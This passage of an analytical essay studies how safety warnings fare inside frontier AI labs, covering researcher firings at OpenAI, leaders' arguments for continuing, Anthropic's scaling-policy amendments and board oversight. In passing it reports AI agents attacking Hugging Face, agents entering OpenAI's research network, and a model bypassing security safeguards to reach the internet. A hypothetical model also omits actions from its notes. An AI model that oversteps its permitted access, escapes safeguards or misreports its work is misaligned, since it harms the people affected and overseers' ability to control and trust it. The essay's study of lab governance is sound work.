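Each of them also described the firing on social media. Korbak recalled that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and received no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and called the firings "pretextual". Wang thought the message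 to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next, without being told why".

OpenAI's side came partly from an internal memo that an unnamed research leader sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the letter became public. OpenAI later gave the memo to NPR. The research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In a public statement on 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute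 over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. It told NPR that they had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work with the group was part of the problem. Yet Forlini found that OpenAI didn't link the firings to communication with METR when it described a pattern of misconduct to *Fortune*. METR declined to comment.

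### Two frames for the same conduct

The two sides may disagree less about what the researchers did than about how to interpret it. Nobody disputes that Korbak talked to METR a great deal, and Wang accepts that she opened an email meant for someone else. OpenAI treats such conduct as a question of whether staff can keep information secure, while the researchers see it as a question of whether staff can do safety work that depends on outsiders. People who accept the company's frame will want to know what the policy was, and those who accept the other will ask who benefits from the researchers' absence.

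Both sides also tried to establish their own legitimacy, much as Kaplan's managers did. OpenAI presented itself as a careful employer by citing a thorough investigation and clear policies, and it cast doubt on the researchers' character by talking about trust. If colleagues stop trusting someone with information, they may also stop trusting what he tells them about why he left. The researchers opened their letter with their experience, reminded readers that Altman had promised outside access, and quoted Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI scientist, on the danger of losing monitorability. They were asking the company to keep its own promises, which is much harder to reject than an outsider's criticism.

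The company used its memo to agree with the recommendations, which was probably the cleverest move by either side because it suggested that the firings weren't about safety. But it also gave critics a statement to check the company's conduct against. A company that endorses outside scrutiny in a memo and then restricts it can be accused of decoupling.

The researchers seem to have had the harder task. Their sensebreaking was meant to make colleagues doubt that OpenAI still welcomed open disagreement, but they also urged those colleagues to keep disagreeing openly. A colleague who came to share the doubt might well ignore that advice.

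OpenAI's silence about the details may be sensehiding, but employers often have legal reasons not to discuss why they fired someone, and publishing the details of an information breach could make it worse. The silence also means the researchers can't rebut the charge, because they haven't seen it. They complained, for instance, of internal rumours about a board-level memo that nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

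### What the people who stayed could safely say

Suppose the researcher who found the 12 odd runs works at OpenAI and wants to ask a friend at METR whether other labs have seen anything similar. She would probably have sent the message in September, but in October she has to work out what the firings mean for her.

If the company's account is right, she is safe as long as she follows the policies, but if the researchers are right, following the usual practice won't protect her. She may think it four times as likely that the company is telling the truth and still not send the message, because she would lose only a conversation by wrongly staying silent but would lose her job by wrongly sending it. The firings could therefore silence her even if OpenAI was entirely justified. The memo's assurance about raising concerns doesn't help her much, because she already knew that she could raise a concern.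 She didn't know whether the company would count the way she did it as a breach.

Clear rules would help her more than learning which side was right. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and a page of examples would let her send the message or drop it without judging anyone's honesty. If the company's own account is true, it would have less to lose from adopting this recommendation than any of the others.

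Schildt and colleagues' types don't predict whether staff would accept or doubt the official account. Fear of superiors should make people commit to it quickly, but gossip among peers should spread doubt, and Forlini describes continuing conversation and controversy among the company's staff during the week after the firings. Both effects could occur in the same people, who might argue at lunch but keep quiet in meetings.

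No published evidence shows whether staff became quieter. The claim that they did comes from three people OpenAI had just fired, who had friends inside the company but were also arguing their own side. A rough test would be to circulate a letter similar to the open letter of July 2026, which supported "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. Korbak and colleagues say 394 OpenAI employees signed that letter. If far fewer signed now, that would support the claim, though some people might refuse only because they disliked the wording. OpenAI could look at better evidence, such as how often its safety staff contacted outside evaluators before and after October, but a drop might only mean that the Hugging Face investigation had ended.

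### Which account is true

We can't determine from these concepts why OpenAI fired the three. The concepts apply equally well whether the company invented a pretext or enforced a reasonable rule against people who sincerely thought it unfair. In either case, the company would talk about trust and the people it fired would talk about safety.

Some of the disagreement is factual. The IT department's records would show whether Wang asked it to remove her access, and the executive's messages would show how quickly she owned up. OpenAI must know what its written policies were when Korbak sent each message to METR. The board members and executives who discussed Balesni's work with him know what they encouraged. The company holds nearly all of these records, so outsiders can see them only if it releases them or a court orders it to.

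For now, the researchers' account is more specific than OpenAI's, and they would look very foolish if the records contradicted it, which gives it some credibility. But they may have left out episodes that don't help them, and OpenAI alleges several violations, including some the letter doesn't cover. The company's refusal to give details is weak evidence against it, because a cautious employer with a good case might also refuse.

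Both accounts could also be partly true. For example, someone looking for the source of *The Information*'s article might have searched a lot of messages and found real but unrelated breaches by three people. Nobody has confirmed that this happened. Even if it did, OpenAI might have ignored the same breaches by people who caused it less trouble. The most useful evidence would be how the company treated other employees who mishandled similar information, especially those who had nothing to do with safety.

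### How far outsiders get in

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, or to give outside evaluators much narrower access. On 16 November the company announced a pilot programme, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which four organisations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The four are METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, where Balesni was a founding member.

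So the first half of the fear has not come true. The second half is harder to judge, because Altman had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and approves of the four choices, particularly as nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

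Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had changed the standard it measured itself against. The company presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention what Altman had said on 12 September. It has plausibly kept the Accord commitments, but it hasn't kept Altman's promise. This is also a framing contest, and readers can judge it for themselves because both promises are public.

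The pilot gave narrower access than the pledge had promised, but that doesn't show that the firings caused the change. OpenAI might have narrowed the access anyway, once its lawyers and security staff had thought about what "employee level" would mean. Some limits are easy to defend, because OpenAI's own agents had recently got into its research network.

Limits on access still affect whose account prevails. OpenAI has protocols covering the scope of each assessment, secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, the settling of disputes and when assessors may publish. Assessors can't form a rival explanation of something outside the agreed scope, so nobody has to hide or discredit one. The discussions with employees could matter most, because they give staff an approved way to talk to METR again. Whether staff use them to raise anything awkward will depend on what they concluded in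 October about the colleagues who used to do so.

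## What leaders who accept the risk tell their staff

Unlike the NASA managers who launched Challenger because they thought its seals would hold, leaders of frontier labs often say publicly that what they are building could cause a catastrophe, and they keep building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Days earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase.

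A safety researcher achieves little by saying that AI is dangerous at a lab whose leaders already accept the risk. Her chief executive agrees, and may already be using the danger to argue for carrying on, so the dispute is about what follows from it. The leaders can still set aside a particular warning, because a head of research can believe that AI might kill everyone without knowing whether 12 odd test runs matter.

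### Words that stand in for action

The idea of decoupling, which Ali and colleagues applied to ethics work at technology companies, comes from a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them to, whether or not the structures help with the work. When the structures conflict with the work, an organisation can keep both by separating them. People maintain the separation by not inspecting the work too closely and by assuming that everyone is acting in good faith. For example, a lab would be decoupled if its safety committee met every month but its training team never read the minutes.

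Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that organisations face groups with incompatible demands, and can satisfy one group with talk, another with decisions and a third with action. He thought talk could replace action as well as lead to it. A chief executive who has just published a long essay on the dangers of AI may face less pressure to delay a model than one who has said nothing. Brunsson treated hypocrisy as a property of the organisation, which can be hypocritical even if everybody in it is sincere.

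Hypocrisy is hard to identify from outside, because someone who believes that rivals will build dangerous AI regardless can consistently warn about it and build it too. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap", since everyone involved seems to believe in the risk and nobody believes they can stop alone. It is fairer to judge a lab by whether it has done what its leaders' own arguments require than by whether it has stopped building AI.

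### Four arguments for carrying on

Leaders have mostly made these arguments in public documents, which staff read along with everyone else. Some of the reasoning is also part of recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Rivals then take more interest in that practice, an example of what he calls a "race to the top".

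The most common argument is that others will build the technology anyway. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, starts from the premise that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused to put safety measures in place while the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concludes that it can't commit to meeting its own recommendations for the industry unless others do too.

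Every leading lab can make this argument about the others, and each one that acts on it makes the premise truer for the rest, as in Weick's idea of enactment. The argument is especially awkward for the lab in front. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. Amodei answered that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A leader that stopped would soon fall behind. That is a decent reason not to stop alone for years, but it doesn't settle how fast a company should go in the meantime.

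Leaders also argue that safety work needs frontier models. In his September essay, Amodei says the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models, people who want to make AI safe have to work near the frontier.

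In the same essay, Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, researchers have no urgent need for new ones. A defender could reply that researchers have to check each generation, because a method that works on this year's model may fail on next year's. That is true, but a lab could still learn what it can from one generation before training the next. Amodei now accepts something close to this, arguing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So the premise used to justify carrying on in 2023 had become a reason to slow down by 2026.

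Altman made OpenAI's best-known argument for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a post from February 2023. He argued that people and institutions need time to understand a new technology and adapt to it, that they learn most from using it, and that a series of small steps gives them fewer shocks than one large one. He concluded that OpenAI should release models as it develops them and correct what goes wrong, which the company calls "iterative deployment".

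David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports until he resigned, calls this trial and error. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. OpenAI could answer that everyone learns from small failures how to prevent large ones, and that holding models back only makes the eventual step larger. That argument holds as long as people can recover from each failure, which Robinson doubts. It also applies only to models that people outside the company can use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased ones.

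The fourth argument is about incidents. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Amodei's September essay explains the reasoning behind such descriptions. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe, and capabilities are growing quickly. Less severe incidents had also happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Amodei concludes that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

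Calling an incident a "warning shot" is normalisation of deviance in reverse, because it treats a harmless outcome as a reason for alarm. But the phrase also makes a company's failure sound like a service to the public, and it draws attention to the next incident and away from the OpenAI staff who had seen agents misbehaving in May and June. It is still useful because anyone who calls an event a warning has more or less promised to change something, and colleagues can ask what. It will no longer imply that promise if a lab uses it about every incident.

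### Staff who stopped accepting the arguments

In May 2024, long before these events, Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, reported his complaint that safety culture had lost out to new products. *Fortune* later reported that his team had never received the computing power OpenAI promised it. A complaint about culture is hard to check, but anyone with the records could compare the computing power promised with the amount delivered. If the report is right, the unkept promise is a clear case of decoupling.

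Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his charge that the two companies were focused on beating each other rather than on acting responsibly. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private.

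Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. A critic in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon gave no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders disregarding a warning. But he was mainly objecting to the companies' announced strategy of racing, which can be shown without leaked emails. The lack of such evidence would be a serious gap if he were accusing someone of hiding a memo.

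Some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him and stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another safety researcher, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to another Fortune article (2026).

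Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement. It is still striking evidence about uptake, because the person responsible for the work believes in the danger and could say so. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have disagreed less about the size of the risk than about whether someone who believes in it should keep working there.

Robinson's resignation became public at the start of October, after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the reports for 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that AI firms weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. He wanted labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson was well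 placed to know whether his reports affected any launch, but outsiders can't tell from the finished reports whether executives weighed each one or had already decided.

On 8 October, in the week after it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies*. In a talk excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he said that companies race "even when they're led by people with goodwill", because those that don't will disappear, and that the way out is rules that apply to all of them. On this view, a chief executive can't do much about the risk, even if a researcher persuades them of it.

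The drawback of following Bengio's advice is that the people who leave are those most likely to worry about an odd log. Those who remain will on average find the leaders' arguments more convincing, so agreement inside the company will appear to grow without anyone changing their mind. But worried employees who stay lend the company their reputations. Which drawback matters more depends on whether they could change the company's decisions by staying.

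Many of those who stayed are unhappy too. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

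This seems to contradict Marks, who had said that senior people worry more. Both could be right, because an executive may worry deeply about superintelligence and still not know what the newest model did in last week's tests, having seen only a summary. "Out of touch" might also be a polite way to say that executives understand the risk and won't act on it. Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen worried people could be a small minority of the staff. A lab could learn more by asking its executives and its safety researchers, separately, to describe the three most worrying results of the past month. If the lists barely overlapped, the executives would literally be out of touch.

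### Decisions that changed

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining (the initial training stage) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, or later if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Ortutay quotes him as saying no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

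Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This counts against decoupling in its simple form, because staff who leave the pretraining team no longer work on pretraining. However, the account comes from Amodei, and the delay may have cost Anthropic less than it sounds. Its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though we can't be sure that was the reason.

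Amodei also proposed that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will start by waiting 14 days. It can fairly say that this is a trial and that its rivals aren't waiting at all. Still, the company plans to do less than it advises, and the gap can be measured with unusual precision.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The model had already done what people feared, so the delay shows that the company responded to an event, not that it listened to a warning. The News International reported in early October that training was paused, while *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*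 (Newsradio 600 KOGO, 2026) mentions a delayed release, so the reports could describe the same decision or two different ones.

There is less evidence on restricted releases. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that British officials pointed to Anthropic's decision to limit a less-protected version of its Mythos 5.1 model to a few American organisations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that "could" slow its releases, though they may never slow one.

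None of these accounts identifies a researcher whose report changed the decision, so they show that the company acted but not how the concern reached the people who made the decision. In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind, the recent acceleration in AI progress and the Hugging Face attack. This suggests that events influence leaders more than memos do, although a chief executive explaining himself in public will naturally cite things the public knows about, and an earlier internal memo may have shaped how Amodei interpreted the attack.

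A company can also change when staff get to object. OpenAI has moved its safety work into its research organisation. According to The Next Web, Mark Chen, who leads research, argues that this involves safety staff in decisions about a model from the start, instead of making them a final checkpoint before launch. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted much the same thing. Critics answer that a safety team has less power to block a product if it reports to the head of research. Both points seem right, and the second matters most when early advice has failed.

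### Promises made before the evidence

Suppose the lab in the invented example had promised a year earlier not to release any model whose notes left out an important action in more than 3 percent of test runs. The model's rate was 4 percent, so it would have failed, and the product manager could no longer settle the matter by calling it a known issue. The test designer could still argue that a test with a stray answer file doesn't count, and executives could still change the rule.

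Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best public record of what happens to such promises. The 2023 version committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. PC Gamer quotes its statement that Anthropic would have to pause training if its scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The later changes, most of them listed in the policy's changelog, include the following:

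| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold | More room for judgement |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it | More room for judgement |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its level 3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders | Lower standard |
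| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of rivals; required regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review | Freer to continue, but has to explain more |
| April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger oversight |
| July 2026 | Ruled that AI's contribution to research doesn't cross a threshold unless overall progress speeds up; let fewer staff see unredacted risk reports | Harder to trigger, less open internally |

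The early rules did have some effect. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it had sometimes been unable to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and had applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, including filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A rule should work this way when the evidence is ambiguous, because the people who wanted to go ahead couldn't win just by pointing to the doubt. Anthropic says, though, that the cost of these safeguards was reasonable.

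The promise to pause would have required a far greater sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped it before having to keep it. The company said that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In 2023, Anthropic had already expected to need help from governments at the higher levels, and hoped they would have seen the danger by then.

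Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In its defence, Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. The company says it considered this and decided it would undermine the policy's purpose. An open amendment is more honest than that kind of decoupling, because employees can read it and decide whether to stay. It still gives reason to doubt that fixed rules will hold. A board member contrasted the new, more flexible approach with being tied to the mast, but Ulysses asked to be tied there because he knew he would later want to be released.

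Anthropic's policy is harder to set aside than NASA's launch constraint, which the manager of the booster project kept waiving. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its policy have to propose an amendment, and the board has to approve it after consulting the trust. But in both organisations, the people the rule was supposed to restrain had a say in lifting it.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A document dated the day before said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based the filing's claim on its expectations of future models, and says that both statements can be true.

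Anthropic was candid in declaring the threshold met nine days before its shares began trading, although a company selling shares also has to tell buyers about its risks. The declaration automatically triggered very little. Under the July policy, Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race, so the six-week delay announced later that month was probably voluntary. Staff who were glad of it have no assurance that the company will choose to delay a model next time.

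Amodei's November essay contains a broader promise. If Anthropic's leaders ever stopped believing that they could build AI safely, "we would stop". But this depends on what the leaders believe, so nobody else can check whether the condition has been met. The company's published safety goals are easier to check. Anthropic planned to build a better way of finding holes in its safeguards by 1 January 2027, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. A goal like this gets staff to do useful work, but it doesn't make anyone give up a launch.

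A notice period would make promises of restraint more reliable without making them permanent. Anthropic is currently allowed to publish a policy change on the day it takes effect. If changes took effect only six months after the board approved them, executives with a release nine days away would have to apply a rule they couldn't have rewritten with that release in mind.

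## What boards know and how they judge it

Directors work part-time and rely on executives for most of what they know. A researcher who can't persuade her chief executive may hope the board will overrule the decision, but the directors may have heard about her concern only from the person who rejected it.

In *Strategists on the Board* (1999), Terry McNulty and Andrew Pettigrew examined how far chairmen and other part-time directors influence strategy at large British companies. All the boards took strategic decisions by accepting or rejecting executives' proposals. Some also shaped proposals while executives were still developing them. Only a minority influenced strategy continuously, including how executives went about making it. Directors' influence depended partly on how they ran their meetings and on their informal conversations with executives between meetings.

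If a lab's board votes only on finished proposals, it will learn about the 12 unusual test runs after somebody has listed them as a minor open item, if at all. The directors could still refuse to approve the release, but nothing in the proposal would give them a reason to. A director who talked to the head of monitoring every month might hear about the runs earlier. In 2023 some of OpenAI's directors went around their chief executive for information and dismissed him because of what they learned.

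### What OpenAI's directors believed

On 16 November 2023 four OpenAI directors signed a document removing Sam Altman as chief executive: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Much of the evidence about what the directors were thinking emerged in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission.

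McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure was designed to resist pressure from investors, but that the board relied on the company's leaders to keep it informed. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them. Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed.

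Toner said there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her describing a "pattern of behavior" involving his candour and his resistance to oversight. A pattern is a good reason to distrust someone, but it is hard to explain to people who haven't seen it, because each example can look trivial by itself.

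The directors' main document was a 52-page memo by Sutskever. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he prepared it at the board's request and had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it only to the three independent directors because he expected Altman to find a way to shut the discussions down.

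The board had come to rely less on Altman's account, largely by relying on Murati's instead. Sutskever hadn't spoken to several of the people whose experiences the memo described, and told the lawyers that doing so hadn't occurred to him. One section concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position, but later realised he had only heard about it second-hand. The memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he didn't know whether they had.

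Murati's testimony later supported part of that account. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. She testified that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. If Murati is right, the directors reached a correct conclusion about this episode before they had checked it properly.

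It is debatable whether this was a safety concern. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and when OpenAI summarized the firm's findings in March 2024, it blamed a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development. But a board can't easily separate trust from safety, because directors who can't believe the chief executive about whether a safety review took place don't know how safe the product is. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, argued that a board shouldn't accept a chief executive skipping a review and misleading others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

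### What staff and investors heard

The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the conspiracy theories that followed. Two days later the board added that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. This explained why his conduct mattered, but the board still did not say what he had done. WilmerHale found that the directors had not given key stakeholders advance notice, made a full inquiry, or let Altman respond to their concerns.

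McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is defensible in principle, since a charity that exists to benefit humanity might have to close its own company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but thought the answer that week was definitely no. Staff were now more concerned with whether they would have a company to work for than with Altman's honesty.

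Murati was in the best position to give the staff a different account. She had supplied much of the evidence, and the board had just made her interim chief executive. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision but seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with directors had contributed to it. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Kaplan's study of framing contests, managers had to establish their own legitimacy as well as their frame's. OpenAI's outside directors had little standing with the staff, and Murati didn't use her own standing to support them.

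The directors also misjudged how people would react. WilmerHale concluded that they hadn't expected to destabilise the company. Even Sutskever, who worked there, had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

### A poor explanation or a better offer

More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire everyone at OpenAI. The board may have lost because it never gave staff a persuasive explanation. Or the staff's equity and Microsoft's offer may have been enough to make them oppose the board however good its explanation was.

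Several facts favour the first explanation. The board had 52 pages of material and showed staff none of it, and employees attacked the directors' process in their letter. The pressure to bring Altman back also began before Microsoft announced late on Sunday that it would hire him. In a text to Murati that night, Altman said the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". This is his account, but it suggests the directors' position was already weak.

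The employees' financial interests support the second explanation. Many owned equity, and news reports at the time described a plan to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Microsoft's offer let them threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Microsoft's role is disputed. Particle News reports Murati's testimony that the company was publicly hands-off and that employees pushed for Altman's return on their own. But her texts from that weekend show that she hoped Nadella could help "undo" the board's choice of a new chief executive and asked him for a public statement of support.

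The best evidence against the first explanation is that Murati and Sutskever both signed the employees' letter. They knew the case against Altman better than anybody, so they would have learned nothing new from a fuller statement by the board. Money doesn't clearly explain their decision either. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about losing his equity and that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati said she feared it would fall apart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, signed because she thought her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety than OpenAI did.

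So people could believe what the board said about Altman and still want him back. They also had to judge what would happen to OpenAI without him, and that depended on what everyone else did. An employee who sided with the board could expect to be left in an almost empty office once most of the staff seemed ready to leave. A longer list of Altman's alleged lies wouldn't have changed that. It might have helped if the board had announced on the Friday who would run the company, and Murati had publicly defended the plan. By Monday, employees had Microsoft's offer, and probably nothing the directors could say would have been enough.

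OpenAI's records could help test this. If employees with little equity signed as quickly as those with a lot, money explains less than it seems to. If most people signed only after they heard about Microsoft's offer, the offer explains more. Without such records, the argument depends on witnesses who all had reputations to protect and were recalling events from more than two years earlier, in a lawsuit brought by the owner of a rival AI company.

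The complaints about Altman got further than such complaints usually get. The directors believed them and fired him, but he was back within days. A safety researcher who persuades the board may therefore also need the board to persuade her colleagues.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board now has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies, including OpenAI's.

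Staff compile safety test results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to an internal Safety Advisory Group. That group assesses the risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can also make decisions without it. The committee can then ask the leaders for whatever it wants, but this only helps if a director knows what to ask for. A report that mentions "some inconsistencies between notes and logs" gives the committee little reason to demand the logs.

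The teams that produce this information have also been changing. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team still exists. The committee should be able to find out easily who is assessing those risks, and it would be worrying if it had to learn this from a newspaper.

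Directors with more expertise may be better at spotting what a report leaves out. Campbell testified that the directors who joined after the 2023 crisis didn't have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit board and the committee. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. Christiano also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. A director who thinks this is much more likely to ask for the logs, provided he knows they exist.

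It is less clear how an employee would tell him. Reports made under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns may reach the board's audit committee, which is separate from the Safety and Security Committee. California requires quarterly reports to directors, but most odd results won't qualify for them. The three researchers dismissed in October wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, but only after losing their jobs. That committee could give every employee an address that goes straight to its members, and promise that executives won't see the messages first.

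### Anthropic's trust and its founders

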